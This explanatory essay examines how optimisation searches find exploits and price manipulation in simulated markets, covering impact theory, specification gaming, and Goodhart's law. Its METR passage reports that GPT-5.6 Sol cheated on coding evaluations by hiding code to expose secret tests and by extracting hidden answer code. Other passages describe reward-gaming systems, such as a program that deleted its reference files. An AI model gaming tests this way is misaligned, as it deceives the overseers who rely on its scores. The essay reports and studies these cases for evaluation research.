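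Fixed random numbers also let a researcher measure how much of the price rise the evolved trader caused. The researcher could delete the purchases around tick 2,000 from the winning list and run the same market again. Any difference in the price afterwards would be due to those purchases and the other traders' responses to them.

### Is one case enough?

Mizuta ran the search only once. He argues that this is enough because he set out to learn whether an artificial intelligence could discover manipulation without its builder intending it, and one case shows that this is possible.

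The reply is correct, though limited. The result refutes the belief that a search never produces manipulation unless its designer asks for it. The search started from random lists and optimised only profit, yet it ended with a list that inflates a price and sells to the traders who follow. The programmed traders were easy to lead and the random numbers were fixed, but a test of whether something is possible can use favourable conditions.

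Mizuta did not ask for manipulation, but he put a trader with no position limit into a market full of trend-followers and rewarded it only for profit. An experienced trader who read that description might well have predicted the manipulation. This could matter a great deal legally, because a builder who could have foreseen the behaviour has a weaker excuse than one who could not.

The abstract describes manipulation as "an optimal investment strategy", but the search tried far too few of the possible lists to establish that nothing better exists. A lawful strategy might have earned more in the same market. One case also doesn't show how often a search would find manipulation, or whether it would do so with traders who are harder to lead. And because the list can't respond to prices, the experiment doesn't show whether a program that could actually trade would learn the same manipulation.

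That last gap matters most for Mizuta's own concern. A firm trading on a real exchange would use a program that reacts to the market, not a fixed list of trades. It would probably train the program in a simulator built to resemble the real market, then run it against traders that were not in the simulator. Manipulation would reach a real market by this route only if the search found it in the simulator and it still worked on the real exchange. Mizuta's experiment shows that a search can find it. He concludes that regulation may be needed, such as a duty on builders to prevent manipulation, but how urgent that is depends partly on how likely the manipulation is to work outside the simulator.

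### Later versions and replications

The study was published in several versions, but they all report one experiment, so they don't add independent evidence. Besides the original paper of May 2020, there is Mizuta's paper for that year's conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, a technical report for the same society, and a version for the IEEE Symposium Series on Computational Intelligence. The record of the IEEE version, last revised in January 2021, has the same abstract and conclusion as the original.

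Mizuta returns to the subject in a 2022 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Financial Markets*, which contrasts a "good AI" for designing better markets with a "bad AI" for manipulating them. No other research group appears to have published a replication of the original search, with the same market or with different random numbers.

*How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?*, another study Mizuta published in 2020, also uses an artificial market, but Mizuta programmed the manipulation himself. The study therefore measures how well a known trick works and can't show whether a search would discover it. The trick is spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading in order to move the price. The spoofer makes an illegal profit when it shows more false orders than there are genuine orders waiting in the book, and spoofing makes prices more volatile and the market less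 efficient. Mizuta and Yagi returned to the subject in 2026, in a conference presentation with the same title.

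## When does a simulated market pay a trader to push the price?

Mizuta's evolved trader made money because trend-followers pushed the price higher after it bought. A simulated market can also reward a trader for pushing the price when nobody follows, if the market's formula for price impact has the wrong shape. By 2010, economists had worked out much of the theory of which shapes prevent this.

### Impact that lasts

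Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, define a price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. The definition doesn't require any intention to mislead, so "profitable round trip" is a clearer name. They prove that if price impact is permanent and doesn't vary over time, it has to be proportional to trade size, or a trader who can make enough trades will find a profitable round trip.

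Suppose a share starts at 100, a trade of n shares permanently moves the price by √n, and the trader pays or receives the new price. A trader who buys nine shares one at a time raises the price by 1 with each purchase, paying 101, 102 and so on up to 109, for a total of 945. Selling all nine in one order then lowers the price by only 3, to 106, so the trader receives 954 and makes a profit of 9. If impact were linear instead of square-root, with each share moving the price by 1, the same sale would lower the price by 9, to 100, and the trader would lose 45.

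| | Square-root impact | Linear impact |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of nine single purchases | 945 | 945 |
| Price after selling nine at once | 106 | 100 |
| Proceeds of the sale | 954 | 900 |
| Result | profit of 9 | loss of 45 |

The profit comes from buying the shares one at a time and selling them all at once. A trader who bought nine at once and sold them one at a time would lose 45 under the square-root formula. The original plan loses money with five shares, roughly breaks even with six, and earns 3,950 with 100.

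Under linear impact, the price always ends a round trip where it started, and the trader loses half the sum of the squared trade sizes. Here that is half of 9 + 81, or 45. Selling the shares one at a time would cut the loss to 9, but no way of splitting the trades makes a profit.

Huberman and Stanzl prove their result by finding a profitable round trip for each way that price impact can depart from a straight line. If a purchase moves the price more than a sale of the same size, the trader buys many times and then sells many times. The gain grows with the square of the number of trades, while the cost of trading grows more slowly, so enough trades always make a profit. If large trades have less than proportional impact, the trader buys in small pieces and sells in large ones. If they have more than proportional impact, the trader does the reverse. For example, suppose the price starts at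 100, a trade of two shares moves it by 4, a trade of one share moves it by 1, and each trade executes at the price after its own impact. Ten purchases of two shares cost 2,440, and selling the 20 shares one at a time brings in 2,590.

Random news makes these profits uncertain but does not remove them. As the number of trades rises, expected profit grows faster than the standard deviation of profit, so the Sharpe ratio has no upper limit. Huberman and Stanzl call this a quasi-arbitrage and argue that a market that allowed one could not last, because traders would want to trade without limit.

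Linear impact protects a market only if the theorem's other conditions also hold, including that impact stays the same over time. In an example from the article, a share starts at 10, the first two trades move the price by 1 per share, and the third doesn't move it at all. A trader who buys one share at 11 and another at 12 can sell both at 12 in the third trade and gain 1. A simulator in which trades move the price more in the morning than in the afternoon could therefore reward pushing the price, even with linear impact.

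The theorem also assumes that other traders do not react to the trader's orders. Suppose that after the nine purchases under linear impact, trend-followers raise the price by another 10. The trader then sells at 110 instead of 100, and the loss of 45 becomes a profit of 45. Mizuta's simulation had trend-followers of this kind, so linear impact would not by itself have prevented the manipulation he found.

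### Impact that fades

In real markets, part of a trade's price impact fades. The simplest case is temporary impact, which affects the price of one trade and is gone by the next. Huberman and Stanzl show that temporary impact need not be linear, as long as permanent impact is.

Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, extended the theory to impact that fades gradually. In the notation of Curato, Gatheral and Lillo (2014), in *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact*, the price at time t is

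S(t) = S₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(v(s)) G(t − s) ds + noise

where v(s) is the rate of trading at an earlier time s, f gives the immediate impact of trading at that rate, and G gives the share of the impact that remains after a delay. Gatheral shows that if impact fades exponentially, losing the same fraction in each period, then f has to be linear. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) cites a broader result, which is that nonlinear impact allows profitable round trips unless G is infinite at a delay of zero.

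A trader can still profit from pushing the price when the impact fades, if they finish before much of it has faded. In the square-root example, if half of the accumulated price change fades before each new trade, the nine purchases lift the price only to about 102 and the round trip loses 34. If only 1% fades before each trade, the round trip makes a profit of about 6. Gatheral's traders can act as fast as they like, so they can always trade before much of the impact fades. A simulator that allows one trade a day limits their speed, so fast enough fading could prevent the profit.

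Studies of real trades suggest that impact fades as a power of the delay, quickly at first and then more slowly. If immediate impact grows as the trading rate to the power δ, and impact fades as the delay to the power −γ, Gatheral's conditions for ruling out profitable round trips are

γ + δ ≥ 1 and γ ≥ 2 − log 3 / log 2 ≈ 0.415

For square-root impact, δ is 0.5, so γ must be at least 0.5. This means impact must fall by at least 90% when the delay grows a hundredfold.

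These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Curato and colleagues chose values that satisfied them and used a standard numerical optimiser to find the cheapest way to buy a given number of shares. The best plans alternated between short, intense bursts of buying and long periods of weak selling. In some cases the expected cost was negative, so the trader would expect to earn money from the purchase. These plans reverse the worked example, because slow selling lowers the price a lot for the number of shares sold, while a burst of buying raises it only a little.

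Curato and colleagues call the result undesirable. They found that the negative costs can be removed either by charging a bid-ask spread or by making impact grow more than proportionally at very high trading rates. Real markets have both features, but a simple formula leaves them out.

### What the measured square root means

Researchers often find that the price impact of large orders grows roughly with the square root of their size. This doesn't imply that anyone could make money as in the first example, because the researchers measured something different.

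The orders in question are metaorders, large orders that a trader splits into small pieces and carries out gradually. Farmer, Gerig and colleagues (2010) explain in *How efficiency shapes market impact* that observed impact is a concave function of the metaorder's size, so doubling the size less than doubles the impact. Nine purchases in a row by one trader are a single metaorder of nine shares. The square-root rule then gives a total rise of 3, from 100 to 103, rather than nine separate rises of 1. If the price follows the square root of the number bought so far, the purchases cost about 919. A sale of nine shares that lowers the price by 3 brings in 900, so the trader loses about 19. The profit in the first example appears only when a simulator applies the rule to each piece as if it were a new order.

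Single trades also have concave impact. Curato and colleagues cite a study of New York shares in which impact grew with volume to the power 0.5 for small trades and 0.2 for large ones. These are immediate effects, and some of the price change may fade. Huberman and Stanzl make a similar point about earlier studies that estimated nonlinear impact and treated all of it as permanent. Either those markets allowed profitable round trips, or the studies were wrong to treat immediate impact as permanent or to assume that impact never varied.

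The measurements are also averages. In his 2008 slides *No Arbitrage and Market Impact*, Gatheral describes how analysts pool all executions of a certain type, across market conditions and across purchases and sales. A trader can't use the average to predict the result of buying nine times and immediately selling everything, especially if the trader does this every week and others notice.

Several models produce nonlinear impact without profitable round trips. In *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014), reversing a large order moves the price considerably more than a simpler model would predict, so a trader can't count on unwinding the position cheaply. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) gets concave impact from orders that flow in against a price move, while the price responds linearly to net trading. Its proof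 that round trips aren't profitable applies to costs measured in logarithms of the price, not money.

None of this proves that real markets have no profitable round trips. The 2014 article describes a machine that pumps money out of markets as highly implausible, but notes that nobody has proved it impossible. It treats the absence of such a machine as a requirement for a sound model. The requirement is reasonable, since traders would compete away an opportunity this simple, but it is assumed rather than measured. The models do show that square-root measurements are compatible with a market where pushing the price loses money. A simulator that copies only the square-root curve can contain a profit opportunity that the real market lacks.

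### A profit too small to notice

A profitable round trip can exist in a simulator and still be hard for a search to find. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested this in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour in response to rewards, to train a neural network over 500 simulated trading sessions. In each session, the network traded for 21 steps and had to finish with no shares.

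In the simulated market, permanent impact grew with trade size to the power 0.1, which is far from linear. An order for ten shares moved the price only 1.26 times as far as an order for one. Large trades also carried an extra temporary cost. The network learned to buy steadily for 20 steps and sell everything on the last, much like the trader in the worked example.

Whether this earned a detectable profit depended on how much the price moved for other reasons. At the two lower levels of volatility, the network's average profit over 1,000 test sessions was significantly above zero. At the highest level, which Tsaknaki and colleagues based on Microsoft's shares in April 2018, neither the network's profit nor that of a strategy computed with full knowledge of the market was significantly above zero. The full-knowledge strategy earned an average of 0.0023 per session in the calmest market. At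 Microsoft's volatility, the standard deviation of its result was 0.28, more than a hundred times that average, so a trader would need over 50,000 sessions to distinguish a profit of that size from luck.

But the network may not have needed profit to guide it. As printed, the reward formula credits it with the price of each share it buys, although a purchase should cost it money. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that the direction of its trades is consistent with this formula, and when they reversed the sign, the network sold first and bought at the end. Because the rules forced it to close its position on the last step, both buying first and selling first led to a round trip that is profitable under the impact formula. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that such round trips are profitable in this simulator than that profit guided the network to them.

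Noise can hide a small profit from an evolutionary search too, unless every candidate faces the same random numbers, as in Mizuta's experiment.

### The network that traded in cycles

Zhou and colleagues found a profit clearly larger than the noise. Their market has 20,000 small traders and one large trader controlled by the neural network. About 70% of the small traders follow the herd, so they are more likely to buy when the return over the past five days is higher. After a 10% rise, their chance of buying is about 65%. The other small traders buy or sell at random.

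Each day the network receives seven numbers, including the price's distance from its fundamental value, the network's own holdings and the day number. CMA-ES tuned the network's 530 weights over 800 generations of 40 candidates, averaging each candidate's result over three sets of random numbers. The search took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

Over 2,000 trading days, the trained network went through 8 to 11 cycles of about 222 days each. In each cycle, it bought heavily for about 26 days, then bought and sold at the same time for 38 days to push the price up. It sold over the next 130 days, then waited about 28 days for the price to move back towards its fundamental value.

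On 20 new sets of random numbers, the network's return over roughly eight years of trading averaged 37.7%, and the best was 51%. The average is only about 4% a year, but buying at the maximum rate and never selling lost 33.4%, because those purchases raised the price, which then fell back. Three simple rules based on the five-day return lost between 0.6% and 3.9%. The network's realised profit, 43.8%, was higher than its total return, so its gains did not come from pushing up the value of leftover shares on the last day.

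A smaller network with 162 weights and no memory of past days did at least as well, so the strategy doesn't depend on one kind of network.

The cycles may not be stable in longer tests. Doubling the test from 2,000 to 4,000 days raised the average return only from 39.0% to 43.2%. Zhou and colleagues report 10 cycles for the longer test in their table but 16 to 20 in their text. If the table is right, the network almost stopped cycling after day 2,000, when its training runs had ended. The day number is one of its inputs, so it might have learned a schedule that ends on that day.

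### What the network was given

Nobody designed the network to manipulate the price, but its simulator has two built-in features that help it do so, both absent from Mizuta's. The search only had to find when to use them. First, when the network buys and sells on the same day, it can trade with itself. These wash trades, a recognised form of market manipulation, push the simulated price up without changing the network's holdings. Second, the simulator halves the herd's response to price changes whenever the network is a net seller, on the assumption that a large seller can hide its sales.

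Zhou and colleagues checked how much the rules mattered by removing them one at a time:

| Rule removed | Average return | Average cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 9 |
| Price impact of wash trades | 39.7% | 7.7 |
| Daily price limit of 10% | 37.6% | 8.7 |
| Hidden selling | 37.1% | 8.8 |

Removing the effect of wash trades slightly raised the profit, which is good evidence that the finished strategy doesn't depend on them. But Zhou and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed in these tests, so the results show only that a strategy learned with all three rules in place still works when any one of them is removed. They don't show whether a search would have found the strategy without the rules, or what would happen if all three were removed at once.

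According to the main text, the network's reward was its final return, but the supplement describes a rerun with "no cycle bonus", which implies that the original reward included a bonus for completing cycles. If it did, the original run would not show that the search discovered cycles unprompted. The rerun is better evidence and largely answers this objection. Trained for 200 generations on final return alone, the network still produced 6 to 11 cycles, and its realised profit rose from 43% to 51%.

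### Is square-root impact necessary?

The article's title states that square-root impact is necessary for these cycles. The natural test would be to rerun the search with linear impact and see whether the network still finds a profitable cycle. Zhou and colleagues retrained their networks with different amounts of capital and strengths of herding, but report no retraining with linear impact.

The claim comes instead from a pair of simplified equations for the price and the network's holdings, with a smooth formula in place of the network. In these equations, a small disturbance grows into a lasting cycle when

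κ(Aβ/2 + Qg) > μ + Qh/N

On the left, κ is the slope of the impact formula when net demand is zero, Aβ/2 measures the herd's response to price changes, Q is the large trader's order capacity, and g is how strongly that trader buys as the price rises above fundamental value. On the right, μ is the daily pull back towards fundamental value, h is how strongly the trader corrects its holdings towards a target, and N is the number of shares.

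A square-root curve is infinitely steep at zero, so Zhou and colleagues limit its slope by allowing for a minimum amount of random trading. The curve is still steep enough to satisfy the condition. A linear formula with the same constant is much flatter and does not satisfy it. But κ is the only term that depends on the impact formula, and a linear formula with a larger constant could have the same κ. So the calculation shows that impact has to be steep near zero, but not that it has to follow a square root.

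The article also contradicts itself about the small traders. The abstract says linear impact makes a market of small traders unconditionally stable, but the main text says it makes the same market unstable at moderate levels of herding.

The simplified equations put the threshold for lasting cycles at capital of about 1.3% of the value of the freely traded shares. Even if the claim about cycles were right, the threshold would not mark where trading becomes profitable. Zhou and colleagues state this plainly, and the networks they trained with capital of 1% also made money.

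Linear impact might not remove the profit in this simulator either. Huberman and Stanzl's theorem does not cover trades that raise the price without changing the trader's holdings. In the linear version of the worked example, the trader needed the price to rise by more than 5 between the last purchase and the sale, and wash trades could produce that rise at little cost. The published description of the model mentions no commission or spread to discourage them. A fair test of linear impact would therefore require switching off wash trades and retraining the network.

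### A fact about markets or about the formula?

Zhou and colleagues give two explanations of the profit that are hard to reconcile. They say the network exploits the herd's predictable behaviour, but also that the cycle needs no herd. Their results better support the second explanation. The herd's net orders reach at most about 23,000 shares, against 3.2 million for the large trader, and when they remove the herd from the simplified equations, the price swings shrink only from 2.27% to 2.17%. They did not report training a network in the full simulation with herding turned off, which would have tested this directly.

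If the herd hardly matters, the price depends almost entirely on the network's own trades, the impact formula, random noise and the 1% daily pull back towards the fundamental value. That pull makes impact fade exponentially. Without the herd and wash trades, the price equation combines square-root impact with exponential fading, and Gatheral showed in 2010 that this combination allows profitable round trips. The worked example has the same combination when 1% of the impact fades before each trade, and the trader still gains about 6. Zhou and colleagues cite neither Gatheral nor Huberman and Stanzl.

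The timing of the network's trades doesn't fit Gatheral's round trip. The network buys over about 26 days and sells over about 130. At steady rates, selling the same number of shares over five times as many days would push the price down about 2.2 times as far as buying them had pushed it up, before any of either effect fades. In the worked example, buying quickly and selling slowly loses money.

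The trader may also profit from the price's pull towards the fundamental value. A trader who knows that value can buy when random news has pushed the price below it and sell when the price is above it, which is ordinary value investing. The network can see the distance from the fundamental value, but none of the simple rules that Zhou and colleagues compared it with could use it, and the researchers never removed the pull from the full simulation. The simplified equations count against this explanation, because without a herd they produce cycles only if the trader buys more as the price rises above its fundamental value, which is the opposite of value investing. But those equations replace the network with a much simpler rule, so the question remains open.

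Mizuta's comparison would help to settle whether the profit comes from the pull or from pushing the price. If a network trained in a market where its trades had no price impact earned nearly as much, most of the profit would come from the pull. If the profit disappeared, the next step would be to keep the small traders and replace the square-root formula with a model that rules out profitable round trips, such as the one from 2014. If wash trades and the visible fundamental value were also removed, any remaining profit from pushing the price would have to come from how other traders respond, as it did in Mizuta's market.

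## Is this specification gaming?

A strategy that profits from a stale price or an unrealistic impact formula scores well without doing what its designer wanted. Machine-learning researchers call this specification gaming, and most exploits in trading searches clearly fit the term. Market manipulation is harder to classify because its profit may be real.

### What the term covers

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a robot arm that was learning to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

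Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" to cover the reward, the training environment and any extra rewards along the way, so exploiting a simulator bug also counts as specification gaming. One simulated robot was supposed to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to a false assumption about the simulator's physics, and expect false assumptions to cause similar trouble in real systems. By this definition, the Sunday quotes in a currency backtest and the seven truthful traders in Chen and Yu's auction are also part of the specification.

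Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, the count is over 70, and Krakovna considers the evidence strong. A list like this shows that many kinds of system game their specifications, but not how often they do, because people have little reason to report searches that went as planned.

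### Three cases from simulated evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such stories, which researchers who evolve simulated creatures and programs had been telling each other for years.

The best-known examples involve Karl Sims, who in the early 1990s evolved creatures made of jointed blocks. When he selected for swimming, some of them twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at impossible speeds. His simulator calculated motion in short steps using Euler's method, an approximation whose errors build up when things move fast. A weight bouncing on a spring shows how large the errors can get. At each step, Euler's method multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωh)², where ω is the rate of bouncing and h is the length of the step. Over a hundred steps, this adds 1% to the energy if ωh is 0.01, but multiplies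 it by more than 5,000 if ωh is 0.3. The simulator worked well for ordinary movements, so testing it on those would not have revealed the problem.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The programs made the braking force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. A force that would have wrecked the plane therefore counted as a gentle landing.

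The third case comes from GenProg, which uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. In one experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The test then had nothing to compare output with, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and the others in its population, although all were still broken.

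Lehman and colleagues count some of the surprising results they collected as legitimate solutions, so a result can be surprising without being gaming. In one example, researchers searched for gaits in which a six-legged robot's feet never touched the ground, which they thought was impossible. The search found one in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows.

### When a measure becomes a target

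Lehman and colleagues connect the illegitimate cases to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes a better-known version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

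Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and trading has an example of each:

- **Regressional:** picking the highest score also picks good luck, as with the best of many backtests.
- **Extremal:** a score that is accurate over the usual range fails outside it. This happened with Sims's swimmers, and it would happen with a strategy that traded a thousand times the normal volume in a simulator without price impact.
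- **Causal:** someone changes the measurement without changing the thing it measures, for example by buying one share at the close to raise the recorded value of a hundred others.
- **Adversarial:** a second party with its own goals takes advantage of the measure. A fund manager who sells options because investors judge funds by their Sharpe ratios is doing this.

### Why a search finds what designers miss

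Designers usually check a simulator by running a few sensible strategies, but a search runs millions, including many that no person would think of, and keeps the ones that score best.

Suppose one random genome in 100,000 triggers a flaw. A designer who inspects 100 random genomes has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. A search that scores a million genomes will encounter it ten times on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the score as

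M = G + ξ

where M is the measured score, G is the true value and ξ is the error. In trading terms, suppose true profits follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $100. The flaw adds $1,000 to the score of one genome in 100,000, regardless of its true profit. Picking the genome with the highest score then gives these results on average:

| Random genomes scored | Chance that at least one uses the flaw | Winner's score | Winner's true profit |
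|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | $250 | $250 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | $440 | $350 |
| 100,000 | 63% | $810 | $180 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | $1,150 | $150 |

Going from 100 genomes to 10,000 improves the winner. With a million, the winner almost certainly uses the flaw, and its true profit is lower than the winner's from 100 genomes. An accurate test of the same million would have found a strategy worth about $490.

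The true profit stays above zero in this example only because the search can still choose the best of about ten flawed genomes. If using the flaw also cost $300 of real money, the winner of the largest search would lose about $150.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a measure may appear to work under weak optimisation and then fail under stronger optimisation. In the table, a trial run with 100 genomes would nearly always look fine. Krakovna and colleagues similarly point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one can end up closer to what the designer wanted.

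How much harm selection does depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the error is independent of the true value and both are normally distributed, stronger selection keeps raising the true value, although the score becomes a weaker guide among the top candidates. They also consider true values with an upper limit and errors that follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more common than under a normal distribution. In that case, stronger selection helps at first, but the winner's expected true value eventually falls back to the population average.

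In one simulation, a program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the program has already shown. The score was calculated as if the user's tastes would drift less than they really did. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the correlation between the score and the user's real satisfaction was 0.8. Yet the version with the highest score had a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. A backtest without price impact also underestimates how much the program changes its surroundings.

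Strong optimisation is not always harmful. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied language models trained on a learned reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If very large errors in the reward are rare enough, loosening the penalty lets the model's true usefulness keep rising. If they are more common, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. In the reward models they measured, large errors appeared to be rare enough. A bug that adds a large fixed profit to a few genomes is closer to the dangerous case, at least for searches big enough to find it.

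### How a flaw spreads

The table treats the search as a series of random draws, but a genetic algorithm also breeds from its winners, whose children can inherit an exploit but not luck. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) models a population in which each child inherits its parent's genes, with small mutations, but gets a new draw of luck. If too few individuals reproduce, selection favours the luckiest and adaptation slows. If the simulator has a flaw, though, a child that makes the same trades as its parent triggers the same bug and gets the same false profit.

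Such a flaw can take over quickly. In Mizuta's search, the best 400 of 10,000 genomes survive into the next generation and produce its other 9,600 members. Suppose one genome exploits a flaw that lets it outscore all the others, and a child with one such parent inherits the exploit half the time. Ignoring mutation, about 25 genomes will have the exploit in the next generation and 625 in the one after, enough to fill all 400 surviving places.

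Partial rewards help the search to reach the flaw in the first place. Suppose a flaw requires five settings of a trading rule to have particular values, and each setting has ten possible values. A random rule gets all five right once in 100,000 tries. But if each correct setting adds some profit by itself, a search can find them one at a time. Say it starts with all five wrong, gives one random setting a random value at each try, and keeps the change if the score rises. With k settings still wrong, it takes an average of 50/k tries to correct one. The whole process takes

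50/5 + 50/4 + 50/3 + 50/2 + 50/1 ≈ 114

tries on average. If the flaw paid nothing until all five settings were right, the search would have no such guidance.

Many trading exploits raise a rule's score even when the rule uses them only part of the time. A rule that makes a tenth of its trades at unrealistic weekend quotes gains a little, and a rule that makes half of them there gains more. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result, which also makes the search more likely to find the loophole first.

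Designers sometimes add partial rewards deliberately, a practice called reward shaping. Krakovna and colleagues describe a program that steered a boat in a racing game and earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. The points were meant to encourage progress, but the boat circled, hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race. Shaping is safer when the reward equals the change in some measure of progress, because a boat that returns to its starting point then earns nothing overall. The profitable round trips under square-root price impact resemble the boat's circles.

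### Sorting the exploits

The trading exploits differ in whether they would work outside the test and in whether they go against the designer's wishes:

| Kind of exploit | Example | Would the profit survive outside the test? | Did it miss the designer's intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data artefact | Buying an index at stale closing prices | No, because nobody would sell at those prices | Yes |
| Scoring formula | Selling options to raise the Sharpe ratio | The fees would, but so would the risk of a crash | Yes, if the designer wanted skill |
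| Simulator flaw | Round trips that profit from the shape of the impact formula | Only if real prices responded in the same way, which is unlikely | Yes |
| Fixed opponents | Waiting to buy from sellers who always ask their cost | In part, until the sellers adapted | Not in a study of bargaining, but yes in a program meant for real auctions |
| Price formation | Buying to start a trend, then selling to the traders who follow it | Possibly, since real traders also follow trends | Disputed |

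Some strategies may belong in several rows. Zhou and colleagues' network, for example, may have profited from the impact formula, from its effect on other traders, or from both. Ordinary overfitting has no row because it doesn't require a flaw.

The person most likely to lose money from a data artefact or a simulator flaw is the one who believes the test and trades on it. When a strategy instead exploits its opponents or the way prices form, other traders lose money. A firm that discovered this second kind of exploit might have no financial reason to remove it.

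### Is manipulation gaming?

One argument for treating manipulation as specification gaming is that people who ask for a profitable trading program mean a lawful one, even if they don't say so. Lehman and colleagues note that fitness functions often leave out things that experts take for granted. In one search for lens designs, the winner met every formal requirement but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. Mizuta's winning list likewise met its formal requirement, profit, in a way that a law-abiding trading firm would reject. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* lists algorithmic trading among the settings where such unintended outcomes could be catastrophic.

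The opposing argument is that the search worked correctly and the designer left out a constraint. Sims's swimmers were fast because of an arithmetical error, but Mizuta's trader profited by selling shares to other traders for more than it had paid. People can make real money from market manipulation, which is one reason countries prohibit it. Mizuta also ran the search to find out whether manipulation would appear, and it did.

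These two descriptions are compatible. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a mistake in the specification, not to a fault in the algorithm, and a missing constraint is such a mistake. The Lego task went wrong because its designers did not require the red block to stay the right way up. Krakovna and colleagues also accept that the same behaviour can be a success for someone testing a learning algorithm and a failure for someone who wants the blocks stacked. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and a famous winning move by the Go program AlphaGo at the other, and say there is no objective way to tell the two types apart.

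Whether this is specification gaming therefore depends on what the designer wanted. For a firm that intends to trade lawfully, a program that learns to manipulate prices is gaming its specification. In Mizuta's experiment, the manipulation was instead a finding about what a search for profit can produce.

Making the test more realistic, for example by correcting a stale price or a numerical overflow, removes the false profit from most of the other exploits. Manipulation might remain profitable even in a more realistic artificial market, because real traders also chase rising prices. A constraint against manipulation is also hard to write as a formula, because JPX's description of manipulation refers to conscious conduct.

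### Counting a cheat's score

Once testers know that a system has exploited the test, they have to decide what its score means. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in June with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the result, called the 50% time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete half the time.

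METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, although it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

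The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures could underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.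 OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Suppose a researcher finds that an evolved strategy made half its profit from trades at impossible weekend prices. Subtracting those trades shows how much the other trades made, but not what the search would have found without the flaw, because it developed both sets of trades together. To learn that, the researcher has to correct the prices and run the search again.

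## Is the tendency special to genetic algorithms?

No, other search methods find exploits too. In simulated markets with nonlinear price impact, Curato and colleagues used a standard numerical optimiser and found trading plans with a negative expected cost, and Tsaknaki and colleagues' network learned a profitable round trip through reinforcement learning. The objective and the test determine which exploits exist, while the search method determines which of them a search can reach, how many tries that takes, and what information the search starts with. This starting information matters most for LLM-driven evolution, in which a large language model writes the candidates, because the model has already been trained on a great deal of text about markets.

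### Three searches in one simulator

Kvasiuk and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, applying three methods to the same Bitcoin trading program. Each method used the same prices and the same score, which was profit in 2024 after fees and an estimated cost of price impact. Bayesian optimisation tuned eight of the program's numerical settings, using earlier results to choose which values to try next. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, rewrote parts of the best program found so far. MadEvolve, the researchers' own system, evolved a population of programs.

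| Method | Versions tried | Profit in 2024 | Profit in 2025 (held out) | Sharpe ratio in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original program) | – | $83,000 | $47,000 | 3.82 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 120 | $225,000 | $103,000 | 4.15 |
| Claude Code | 200 | $584,000 | $340,000 | 3.54 |
| MadEvolve, whole strategy | 1,059 | $973,000 | $473,000 | 5.11 |

All three search methods made the program trade in larger amounts because it was scored on profit. Bayesian optimisation raised the setting that converts forecasts into positions from 10,000 to 49,816, just under the maximum of 50,000. Claude Code and MadEvolve each increased the 2024 trading volume about ninefold. Claude Code's score had reached about $460,000 by version 110, largely because of a rule that puts disproportionately more money behind strong forecasts. In 2025 its final program earned seven times as much as the original but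 had a lower Sharpe ratio, so much of the gain probably came from larger trades.

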